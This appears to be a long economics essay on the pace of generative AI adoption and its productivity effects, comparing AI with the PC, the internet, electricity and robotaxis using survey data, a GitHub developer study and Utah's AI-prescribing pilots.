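In Peng's study of the J-curve, computing was a modest drag on productivity across industries for the first four years and had no clear effect for the next four. The gains became statistically significant after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year twelve. If AI follows the same timing, with ChatGPT's release in 2022 as the equivalent of the personal computer's launch in 1981, its first clear gains would come around 2030 and the peak around 2034.

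According to the same article, the boom appeared in national statistics only about 15 years after 1981. This does not quite fit the twelve-year figure, since twelve years after 1981 is 1993, before the boom began, possibly because industries started investing at different times and so reached year twelve in different calendar years. A forecaster who copied the 15 years would expect a national boom from AI in about 2037.

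The dates also depend on when the AI era began, as they do in comparisons of how fast people adopted AI.

| Starting date for AI | First clear gains (8 years) | Peak (12 years) | National boom (15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, the "transformer" design behind today's language models | 2025 | 2029 | 2032 |
| 2020, GPT-3 | 2028 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 2030 | 2034 | 2037 |
| 2025, if AI agents that carry out whole tasks are the real equivalent of the personal computer | 2033 | 2037 | 2040 |

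The first clear gains could arrive anytime from 2025 to 2033, a range as wide as the delay. David's forecast was similarly imprecise, with possible dates from the early 1990s to 2021.

The delay Peng describes had three causes, each matching one of the criteria. Components were expensive (improvement during diffusion), the number of internet users grew slowly (network effects), and work had to be reorganised (complementary reorganisation). AI also requires reorganisation, but people already have the internet and devices to run it on, so the second cause is much weaker. This is a reason to treat the time computers took as an upper limit for AI.

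In Goldman's own data, however, spending on AI hardware is rising faster than spending on computers and telecommunications did at the same stage, while spending on reorganising work appears to be rising more slowly than it did in the 1990s. Official statistics may miss some of the spending on reorganisation. A survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implies that American firms will spend about $280 billion on AI-related intangibles in 2026. But if firms are buying the equipment without changing how they work, AI could take longer than computers did to raise productivity.

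### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Goldman's estimate assumes that AI will affect productivity roughly as computers did. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish three kinds of technology and ask which kind AI is.

Electric light made workers faster and safer, but the gain stopped growing once every workplace had it. If a technology like this raises output per hour by 5% as it spreads over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point to yearly growth in that decade and nothing afterwards. A dynamo adds to growth for longer, because it keeps improving and its users invent new products and ways of working. A microscope makes research itself more productive, which increases the supply of new inventions and can raise the growth rate for as long as the effect lasts. Raising yearly growth from 1.5% to 1.8% would make output per hour about 9% higher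 after thirty years than it would otherwise be.

Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI, meaning systems that produce material such as text, code and images, resembles both the dynamo and the microscope. They cite its wide use, its continuing improvement and the new products built on it, along with signs that it helps researchers observe, analyse and communicate. Economies have historically taken a long time to absorb technologies this important, and Baily and colleagues leave open how long AI will take. They also cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their overall earnings. At that stage, firms would have reported the same result whether the technology followed the J-curve or resembled the light bulb.

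The comparison with the dynamo rests on two of the seven criteria, improvement during diffusion and complementary reorganisation. Baily and colleagues treat improvement as a reason to expect larger gains, whereas David also saw it as a possible cause of delay. None of the criteria covers the comparison with the microscope, because they describe how a technology reaches its users, not what happens when it speeds up the invention of other technologies. Computers were also partly a research tool, so their record includes some of this effect, but electricity's record in factories includes very little. If AI's main contribution turns out to be faster research, the history of electric motors will be a poor guide to how large that contribution is.

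### Frey's verification tax

Frey expects AI to raise productivity less than computers did because the two fail in different ways. A spreadsheet can spread a bad number, but it does the arithmetic correctly, and a source found online is the same one that was on the library shelf. People could therefore replace the slow method with the fast one and trust the result. AI systems produce work that looks finished but can be wrong in plausible ways, so someone who understands the subject has to check it. Frey calls this added work the "verification tax".

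Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report. If an AI system drafts it in five minutes and the analyst spends 25 minutes checking it, the firm saves half an hour. If the analyst has to reconstruct the reasoning and look up every source, checking can take 55 minutes or more, and the firm saves nothing. The gain therefore depends much more on how hard the work is to check than on how quickly the system writes.

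Frey supports this with two experiments. In customer support, where the tasks were standard and the answers easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and by much more for new staff. Experienced software developers working on their own projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI, partly because they spent time prompting it and correcting its output. They used early-2025 tools, which later systems have far surpassed, so the 19% is weak evidence about developers today. The difference between tasks that are easy to check and those that are hard to check is more likely to last.

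His argument rests mainly on the need for firms to reorganise around AI and on the power of regulators and similar institutions to hold up its use. Firms would need audit trails, agreed standards of care and records of where each claim came from. Courts, regulators and insurers would have to accept these, and those institutions change far more slowly than AI companies release models. He also warns that a firm that hires fewer junior lawyers or analysts because AI can write the first draft will eventually have fewer senior ones able to check it.

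An optimist would disagree with Frey mainly because he gives less weight to how a technology improves as it spreads. Checking AI output also takes less work if the systems make fewer errors or other software can find them. A computer can already run tests on code and check a formal proof, but it can't confirm in the same way that a legal strategy is sound or a diagnosis is right. If Frey is correct, the gains from AI should arrive first in work that a computer can check, and later in the rest of the economy, once there are rules and habits that let people rely on the output.

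## How fast AI has spread so far

In the second quarter of 2026, 62% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, but Americans used it for only about 6% of their work hours. These measures of adoption and intensity of use come from a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming.

### Adoption by people

Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers whether they use generative AI for their job and whether they use it outside their job, and count anyone who says yes to either as a user. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results in its FRED database as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The newest figures, for August 2026, are in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

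| Quarter | Use for any purpose, ages 18–64 | Use for work, employed people |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| Q4 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| Q2 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
| Q4 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| Q3 2026 (August) | 60.8% | 40.5% |

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* gives 62% for May 2026, which matches the second-quarter figure here. That figure excludes people over 64, so it is probably too high for American adults as a whole. Use varies widely by age in Europe. Watanabe's *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026) cites 2025 Eurostat figures showing that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI, compared with 33% of those aged 16 to 74.

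Use at work fell by almost five points between May and August 2026. It had also fallen in late 2024 before rising again, so one low quarter is weak evidence that adoption has peaked. According to the Stanford researchers, other surveys disagree about the recent direction, with Gallup reporting a continued rise and Jonathan Hartley and his co-authors reporting a fall.

The surveys also disagree about how many workers use AI. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board's household survey found that one in four workers used generative AI on the job, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. A month later Bick, Blandin and Deming put the share at 41%. Gallup put it at 50% in early 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*.

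Some summaries mix incompatible measures. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) states that generative AI reached 53% of the population within three years, and also that the United States ranks 24th in the world at 28.3%. These figures must come from different measures. If only 23 countries exceed 28.3%, the world as a whole can hardly be at 53%, and if the 53% is for the United States, it contradicts the 28.3%.

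### Counting from ChatGPT or from GPT-2

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026), Bick, Blandin and Deming conclude that people have adopted generative AI at work faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that its overall adoption has outpaced both the PC and the internet by an even wider margin. They measure each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product.

In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) use an earlier starting date. They distinguish a technology's first usable product from the later product that became a mass standard. For the PC, these are the Apple II and its rivals in 1977, then the IBM PC in 1981. For generative AI, they are GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in February 2019, then ChatGPT in November 2022. For the internet, they count from its commercial opening in 1995.

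| Technology | Counted from | Years elapsed | Share of workers using it at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 1977 | 7 (in 1984) | 25% |
| PC | 1981 | 3 (in 1984) | 25% |
| Internet | 1995 | 2 (in 1997) | 16% |
| Internet | 1995 | 5 (in 2000) | 26% |
| Internet | 1995 | 6 (in 2001) | 42% |
| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | about 7 (in mid-2026) | 45% |
| Generative AI | ChatGPT, 2022 | about 3.5 (in mid-2026) | 45% |

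AI is well ahead of the PC when both are counted from the same stage. Seven years after its first usable products, AI had reached 45% of workers, while the PC had reached 25%. Counted from the mass standards, AI reached 45% after three and a half years and the PC reached 25% after three. Computers did not reach 46% of workers until 1993, 12 years after the IBM PC, which is consistent with the tracker's claim that AI got there in a third of the time.

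The comparison with the internet depends on the starting date. A straight line between the 1997 and 2000 figures puts internet use at about 21% of workers three and a half years after 1995. The share using AI was more than twice that three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. But seven years after GPT-2's release, AI use was only three percentage points above internet use in 2001, and internet use was still 42% in 2003.

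Neither GPT-2 nor ChatGPT is clearly the right starting point for AI. Very few workers could have done anything useful with GPT-2, which is a reason to start with ChatGPT. But Esposito and Zhang treat the internet of 1995 as a first usable product, so starting with ChatGPT compares an early stage of the internet with a later stage of AI, which favours AI.

Comparing growth over periods when each technology was already in use avoids the need to choose a starting date. The share of workers using a computer rose by 2.4 percentage points a year from 1984 to 1989. The share using the internet rose by 6.5 points a year from 1997 to 2001, or by 4.3 if the period runs to 2003. Internet use jumped 16 points in one year and then didn't change for two years, which seems partly due to a change in how the government asked the question. The share using AI rose by 6.8 points a year from the third quarter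 of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, or by 3.6 if the period runs to August 2026. On this evidence, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet did, and faster than the PC.

Even AI's lead over the PC depends on which survey is right. If one in four workers used generative AI in October 2025, as the Federal Reserve Board found, AI was level with the PC three years after each technology's mass-market standard appeared, and nearly level on the earlier dates.

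### What an adopter had to do

Bick, Blandin and Deming's question about work is a fairly close match for the one about computers that the US government asked workers between 1984 and 2003. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that they modelled their question on it. Workers usually paid nothing for either technology. However, an employer in 1984 had to buy a machine for each worker or group of workers, whereas an employee can open a chatbot without the employer's knowledge.

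For use at home, the match is much worse, because most people with a chatbot account pay nothing for it. Epoch AI reports that 6 million of ChatGPT's 110 million users (5.5%) paid in January 2024, and 20 million of 500 million (4%) paid by April 2025. Paying users more than tripled, but the number of free users grew faster. A forecaster who counts only people who have spent money on AI, as every PC owner had on a PC, would find far fewer adopters.

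How often people use AI matters too. The Stanford researchers report that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day. Since 62% of working-age Americans use it at all, about 15% use it daily. Past surveys of telephones or refrigerators did not need to measure how often people used them, because people who had bought one generally used it daily.

Counting people rather than households makes AI's spread look slower. Esposito and Zhang compare the 39% to 45% of adults who used generative AI five and six years after GPT-2 with the share of households that had internet access after five years, owned a PC after 22, or had electric service after 26. But a household counted as having electricity if anyone in it did, while AI surveys count individuals. If 60% of adults used AI, every household had two adults, and users were scattered at random, 84% of households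 would contain at least one user. Users tend to live together, so the household figure would be between 60% and 84%. Counted by household, AI would be further ahead of electricity.

### The education gap

Comparing two technologies at the same level of use, whatever year each reached it, also removes the effect of their starting dates. Watanabe did this to compare the gap in use between people with more and less schooling. For each European country, he took the share of people who used generative AI in 2025 and found the year in which about the same share used the internet. In Spain, for example, 38% used generative AI in 2025 and 37% used the internet in 2003.

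| Spain | All | Low education | High education | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI, 2025 | 37.9% | 20.2% | 50.6% | 30.4 points |
| Internet, 2003 | 36.6% | 14.9% | 71.2% | 56.3 points |

The gap was smaller for AI than for the internet in 15 of the 16 countries that Watanabe could match. The median gap was 29 points for AI and 56 points for the internet. This does not necessarily conflict with the American finding that early users of generative AI and of PCs had very similar education profiles, because that comparison matches the technologies by years since launch, not by level of use.

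The narrower gap between education groups may have less to do with AI than it appears. The comparison leaves out nineteen countries, mostly because they adopted the internet early and their records begin when it was already more widespread than AI was in 2025. Many more Europeans now have degrees, and when Watanabe accounted for this, the gap for AI was smaller by only about 10 points, in seven or eight countries. The low-education group also includes teenagers who have not finished school. In Czechia, 47% of that group used generative AI, compared with 35% of the whole population. The difference between AI and the internet is even less reliable if Watanabe divides one group's share by the other's instead of subtracting, and it is no longer statistically clear once he drops the countries whose internet records begin in the matched year.

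### Adoption by firms

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks. Its AI figures are probably the most quoted, and also the easiest to misread because the Bureau has changed the question twice.

| Period | Question about the last two weeks | Share of firms saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Use of AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | The same | 10% |
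| November 2025 | Use of AI in any business function | 17% |
| October 2026 | The same | 24% |
| From 19 October 2026 | Use of "Super Intelligence or SI" in any business function | Not comparable with certainty |

Esposito and Zhang date the 10% to October 2025, but the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology V6* states that the Bureau collected no data between 1 October and 13 November that year because of the government shutdown. The Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, dates the 10% to September.

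Under the old question, a firm that used AI only to write advertisements or sort out its tax records could truthfully answer no. Adoption rose 2.7-fold in two years in the first series and 1.4-fold in eleven months in the second. Joining the two series would make the rise look more than sixfold in three years.

Nobody can reliably convert the old figures into the new ones. The overall figure rose by about 70%, from 10% to 17%, but *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) found that the new wording raised the figure by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. *Mind the Gap*, by Bick and colleagues, reports that in Europe five times as many firms use AI for any business purpose as use it in production. Bick and colleagues suspect that the new American question still misses some users.

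The latest wording follows an executive order that renames AI in government documents. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, notes that the form explains the new term, so the effect may be small. Still, any sudden change in the figures from November 2026 on could come from the new wording.

In the last results under the old term, 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 21% to 24% in every size group below 50 employees. Since most firms are tiny and most people work for large ones, the share of firms that use AI is very different from the share of workers those firms employ. For example, if 17 of 99 firms with 10 workers each use AI, and so does one firm with 990 workers, then 18% of the 100 firms use AI, but those firms employ 59% of the workers.

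Allen compares an 18% adoption rate from the Census survey with a 78% rate from a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives, which weights firms by employment. He thinks that the weighting and the mix of firms explain much of the difference. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), finds that weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, which accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the two surveys. Most of the rest must come from who answers and what they count as use. Executives may feel pressure to report AI as proof of efficiency, as Allen notes, and firms answering the Census may ignore trivial uses.

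The Stanford researchers report that, on balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some over the next three years. If the firms' executives are right, most future growth will be in how much firms use AI.

### Intensity of use

According to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, the share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026. The share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3% over the same period. Dividing the share of hours by the share of workers suggests that a user with a 40-hour week had AI's help for roughly 5.8 hours in 2024 and 6.4 in 2026. Use per user rose by about a tenth, while the share of workers using AI rose by almost two-fifths. By August 2026 the share of hours had fallen to 5.3%.

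Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. They found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

People in the same occupation also often differ in whether they use AI at all. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that at least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but that only 40% of occupations have at least half of their workers using it. The shares are lower for individual tasks. At least a fifth of the people who do a task use AI for it in more than 40% of tasks, and at least half do in less than 3%.

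Carollo and colleagues reviewed the American evidence up to June 2026 and concluded that most firms were using AI not very intensively or not at all. This fits the other surveys, but a few heavy users, such as software companies, could still account for a large part of total use.

Hours may also be the wrong unit. AI's nearest equivalent to the kilowatt-hour is the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. Epoch AI estimates that tokens per ChatGPT user may have grown up to 20-fold between late 2023 and late 2024. Part of that growth could reflect longer replies, which take the user no extra time and may be worth little. Tokens are a better measure than hours of the demand on data centres, but a worse measure of changes in people's work.

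### Europe and the United States

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues asked the same questions in seven countries in early 2026. They found that 43% of American workers and 32% of European workers used generative AI for their jobs, with European rates ranging from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. In 2025, about 7% of American firms and 4% of firms in the European Union used AI in producing goods or services.

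Differences in jobs, industries and firms, along with workers' age and education, account for 55% of the gap between workers. Adding differences in how much employers encourage AI use accounts for nearly all of it. Workers whose employers provide AI tools are also much more likely to use them, while training makes little difference. Encouragement may not be the cause, because managers may encourage AI most where it is already proving useful. Even so, the result weakens explanations of AI's spread based on price or internet access, since both are much the same in Stockholm and Chicago.

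### From code to released software

Workers in the tracker estimated that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours in the second quarter of 2026. Saved hours raise output only if people use them to produce something. In *Firm Data on AI*, nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found American executives more positive, though measured gains lagged behind the gains they perceived. Carollo and colleagues judge that the effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. Goldman Sachs's timetable, copied from the computer's, also implies a small effect at this stage.

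*Mind the Gap* finds more encouraging results when it compares industries. In the United States, an industry with AI adoption 10 percentage points higher had about 2.9 points more productivity growth between 2022 and 2025, relative to its earlier trend. The researchers found a similar link across Europe, but no significant link there for 2015 to 2019, before generative AI existed. They warn that this does not prove AI caused the growth, since industries that were already about to do well may have adopted it first.

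The gains are easiest to trace in software, because developers leave a record of each step. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because people who appeared not to use AI in the adopter's own year might have been using it privately.

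The tools came in three generations: software that completes a line as the developer types, agents that edit code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone. The increases below are for developers who adopted all three.

| Stage | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 17-fold |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 180% |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 150% |
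| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with fresh human effort, such as reviewing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for a reviewer's time. If code (X) and human effort (H) have equal weight, the output of a stage is

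Y = (0.5 × X^−3 + 0.5 × H^−3)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Start with X and H both at 1, so that Y is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Raising it 2.8-fold, the measured effect on commits, raises output by 24%. An unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%, unless people also reviewed more or AI took over part of the reviewing.

The study was not randomised, and developers may take up a new tool just as they begin a busy project. The researchers reduced that risk by matching only developers who were similarly active on the adoption date, and they ran the same test on coding tools that do not use AI. Their estimates for the first generation can also be compared with an earlier field experiment on the same tool.

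They then looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome browser extension store, but has changed little on SourceForge, a software download site. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. The additional apps may be poor, or good apps may be taking longer to find users, and the data do not distinguish between these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where an improvement would not show up as a download.

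## Which histories fit AI, and for what

Four years after ChatGPT's release, most working-age Americans had used generative AI, but they used it in only about a twentieth of their working hours, and economists could find little effect on national productivity. A history that explains how AI attracted users so quickly may therefore be a poor guide to how heavily people will use it or what they will gain. Forecasters most often compare AI with computers, electricity, cars and telecommunications, but it only partly resembles each.

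### AI on the seven criteria

Chatbots run on phones, computers and networks that people already had. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), who work for the AI company Anthropic and studied how customers use its Claude models, give this as one reason AI has spread quickly, along with the ease of typing or speaking a request. The PC was new equipment that households had to buy, and about 20 years passed after the first mass-market machine in 1981 before most American homes had one. A chatbot is also useful to the first person who opens it, whereas a telephone was useful only once enough other people had one.

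Copying a trained model costs almost nothing, but running it costs money because every answer takes computing time. Carollo and colleagues report that demand from data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips and other inputs. Together with higher software prices, this raised headline inflation.

An AI model that works well for one firm may also be of little use to another until someone gives it the right information. Appel and colleagues suspect that some firms will have to modernise their data at considerable cost before AI can do complex work for them. They also found that business customers were not very sensitive to price, since the tasks they used Claude for most tended to cost more than the others. If that holds generally, lower prices will do little to speed up firms' use of AI, and the main obstacle is not a price threshold like the one that held back reaper sales.

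Most uses of AI don't require anyone's permission, but using it to prescribe medicines does. Utah created an office in 2024 to let companies test AI under relaxed rules. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the industry takes part.

AI is improving much faster than the older technologies did. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year, which cuts the cost of a given task by two-thirds if chip prices stay the same. By Triplett's figures, computing hardware became about 16% cheaper a year, and electric power in the 1890s became only 1.3% cheaper a year.

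The largest disadvantage is what suppliers must spend. Data centres worldwide may require $6.7 trillion, according to the IMF (2026).

| Criterion | AI | Source for AI | Computers | Electricity | Cars | Telecoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital intensity, users | Low: nothing to buy before first use | AI as Normal Technology | High, then falling | High | High | Low for telephones, high for early mobiles |
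| Capital intensity, suppliers | Very high: data centres | IMF | Moderate | Very high | Moderate | Very high |
| Network effects | Weak: useful to the first user | AI as Normal Technology | Weak before the internet | Weak | Weak | Strong for telephones, weak for mobiles |
| Replicability | High for the model, but each answer uses scarce chips | Carollo and colleagues | High | Low: each building needs wiring | High | Low for lines, higher for masts |
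| Regulatory chokepoint | Absent for most uses, strict in medicine | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Complementary reorganisation | Heavy in firms: data and working methods | Appel and colleagues | Heavy | Heavy in factories, light in homes | Moderate | Light |
| Inherited infrastructure | Plentiful: internet and devices | Appel and colleagues | Some: mains power | Little | Some: poor roads | None for telephones, much for mobiles |
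| Improvement during diffusion | Very fast: efficiency triples yearly | Carollo and colleagues | Fast | Slow, then faster | Fast | Slow for telephones, fast for mobiles |

The ratings are judgments. Someone could fairly rate cars higher on reorganisation, since whole towns spread out around them.

AI meets the criteria that govern adoption at least as well as nearly all the older technologies. AI suppliers' costs, which mostly affect intensity of use, are closer to those of electricity and telecoms. The reorganisation that governs productivity is closest to what factories went through with motors and offices with computers. Cars are the weakest match overall, though robotaxis become relevant where a regulator has to give permission.

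### Paying for the data centres

The formula for the yearly cost of a reaper also gives a rough yearly cost for $6.7 trillion of data centres and chips. If they lose 15% of their value a year on average and interest is 8%, the yearly cost is 0.15 plus half of 0.08, or 19% of the price. That is about $1.3 trillion, not counting electricity or staff, or roughly $1,060 for each of the 1.2 billion people Microsoft counted as having used AI. The true figure for AI is lower, because data centres also do other work. Still, few individuals will pay anything like that, so most of the money has to come from firms that use AI heavily.

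Suppliers are therefore building for a level of use that does not yet exist, much as fibre companies did in the late 1990s. Fibre laid in 2000 can still carry traffic decades later, but today's AI chips will be out of date within several years, so a failed AI supplier would leave its customers with less usable equipment than a failed fibre company did.

Suppliers that raise money by selling shares also depend on the stock market. If a company's share price falls by a quarter, it has to issue a third more shares to raise the same sum. A fall could therefore slow the building of data centres even if AI were as useful as before. Investment in electricity grids is also becoming a central constraint on supply, according to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026).

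A shortage of finance or electricity would affect how heavily people use AI before it affected how many use it, unless companies responded by ending free access. It would also make growth figures easier to interpret. The IMF warns that GDP includes spending on data centres immediately but misses much of the later productivity gain, so strong growth during a building boom does not show that firms have learned to use AI.

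### Three uses

The seven criteria give different answers for different uses of AI. The table applies the rule for judging an analogy. Under that rule, a history can provide a path to copy, a bound on how long something should take, or no guidance.

| Use | Adoption | Intensity of use | Productivity effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants for individuals | Upper bound on time, from the PC; a rough path for use at work, from the internet | Nothing | Nothing |
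| Agents that write software in firms | Upper bound on time, from office PCs | Upper bound on time, from factory motors | Upper bound on time, from computers |
| AI that prescribes medicines | Lower bound on time, from chat assistants | Nothing | Nothing |

### Chat assistants for individuals

A PC cost its buyer far more than a chatbot does, and the PC has no advantage on any of the criteria that govern adoption. The time the PC took to reach a given share of people should therefore be an upper bound for AI, and AI has so far taken much less time. This only weakly supports the rule, because everybody already knew how fast ChatGPT had spread.

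The spread of the internet in the late 1990s is similar enough to serve as a rough guide to how AI use at work will grow. Many office workers already had a computer on their desk by then, and employers usually paid for the connection. American workers' use of the internet stopped rising between 2001 and 2003, at about the level that AI use at work has now reached, so a forecast based on the internet would predict slower growth from here. But a change in the survey question may explain part of that halt.

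No past technology's history is much of a guide to how heavily individuals will use chat assistants. Internet use grew as connections got faster, and network companies could add capacity cheaply to fibre already in the ground. Chatbots have the advantage of not needing a faster line to each home, but the disadvantage that each answer costs the supplier money.

Companies' design choices also have a large effect on how much people use AI. In their September 2025 guide in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI introduced its "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use of the thinking models rose sharply.

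Productivity statistics cover paid work. Someone who plans a holiday with a chatbot may save an evening, but the time saved does not raise measured output per hour, so the histories of factories and offices do not apply to this kind of use.

### Agents that write software in firms

AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, should reach 46% of developers in no more than 12 years, the time office computers took to reach that share of workers after the IBM PC. Businesses already delegate more of their work to AI than individuals do. Appel and colleagues found that 77% of business use of Claude through its programming interface was delegating tasks, compared with about half of the conversations on its website. Agents can also work in the code stores and testing tools that developers already use. Employers pay for agents by subscription, whereas in 1981 they had to buy each office worker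 a machine.

Intensity is harder to bound, because an agent can work while its user sleeps. Electric motors are a better comparison than office PCs, since the electricity a factory used did not depend on its workers' hours either. Motors took 20 years to go from 5% of American factory power to about half. Power companies and AI companies both had to invest heavily before they could sell anything, and both technologies require customers to reorganise. AI is easier to copy than motors and improves faster, so agents should take at most 20 years to go from 5% of a typical firm's programming to half of it. This bound is loose, so it is mainly useful as evidence against forecasts of a very slow spread.

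The computer is the closest match for productivity. American industries saw clear gains about eight years after the IBM PC came out. Software firms also need to reorganise, mostly around reviewing what AI agents write, but they have three advantages over the firms of the 1980s: networks already exist, the tools improve faster, and a computer can test much of the output. So eight years is an upper bound, which means clear gains in software by 2030 counting from ChatGPT, or by 2033 counting from the agents of 2025.

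Developers who adopted every generation of AI tool released 30% more software, but total use of new apps did not rise. If that is still true in 2033, the bound will have failed. The bound does not apply to law or management, where the effort of checking AI's work has the opposite effect.

### AI that prescribes medicines

Utah has run two experiments that show what a regulatory chokepoint does to an AI product. The first began in January 2026, when the state let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a briefing by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, calls this a significant departure from the usual state controls on medical practice.

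The second, run by the company Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026 and lets AI issue new prescriptions for acne. A patient pays $4.99 a month, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the stages.

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
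| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | After that | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

Nolla's system can move up a stage only if it agrees with physicians 95% of the time, causes no serious harm, and gets the state's written approval. The third stage, which has the lightest supervision, can start on 28 December 2026 at the earliest. The whole pilot lasts a year, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, so that stage can run for about 40 weeks at most.

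The AI could serve every acne patient in the country immediately, but in the first stage physicians would have to do 2,000 reviews for every 1,000 prescriptions. In the third stage they would do about 100, plus the difficult cases. AI saves physicians' time in the first stage only if each review takes less than half as long as an ordinary appointment.

The trial is also too small to show that rare harms are absent. If none of 500 patients suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one patient in 170, by the usual statistical rule (three divided by the number of patients). That may be enough evidence for an acne cream, but a regulator deciding on heart drugs would need far more patients, and so far more time.

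Doctronic's pilot has moved slowly. About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit, and a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, and the state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) noted that the board's role is advisory, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety targets.

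Doctors could object to Utah's AI prescribing pilot but not stop it, whereas the state can stop it at any time. In this respect, robotaxis are the closest precedent. Cruise lost its permits after one accident, and a serious error by a prescribing system could end a pilot as quickly. AI prescribing could spread faster than robotaxis because a prescribing company doesn't have to buy cars or prepare each city, but it could also spread more slowly because Utah's permission expires after a year and covers few medicines. The spread of robotaxis is therefore no basis for predicting when AI prescribing will spread.

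AI prescribing should take longer than chat assistants did to reach a given share of adults. Both run on the same phones and the same kind of model, and the main difference is that prescribing needs permission.

Adoption is a poor guide to how much of doctors' work AI replaces. Ethan Zuckerman recalls in Prospect that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and has 55% more radiologists than it had then. One hospital group's experience isn't enough to explain the increase, but anyone who inferred that more AI meant fewer radiologists there would have been wrong.

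### Why organisations may set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy as fast as organisations change, as electricity did. Narayanan's slides divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a method, companies build products on it, people start using those products, and then firms, laws and professions adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and laboratory progress mostly affects the first.

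According to their guide, better models may bring smaller gains than people expect because earlier waves of technology have already sped up much of the work that software does well. The work that is still slow is therefore often held up by a rule or by the need for several parties to agree. For example, air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous and obvious cost of not updating it.

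Competition can also offset productivity gains. If AI lets the lawyers on both sides of a case file three times as many documents, each lawyer looks more productive, but the judge has three times as much to read.

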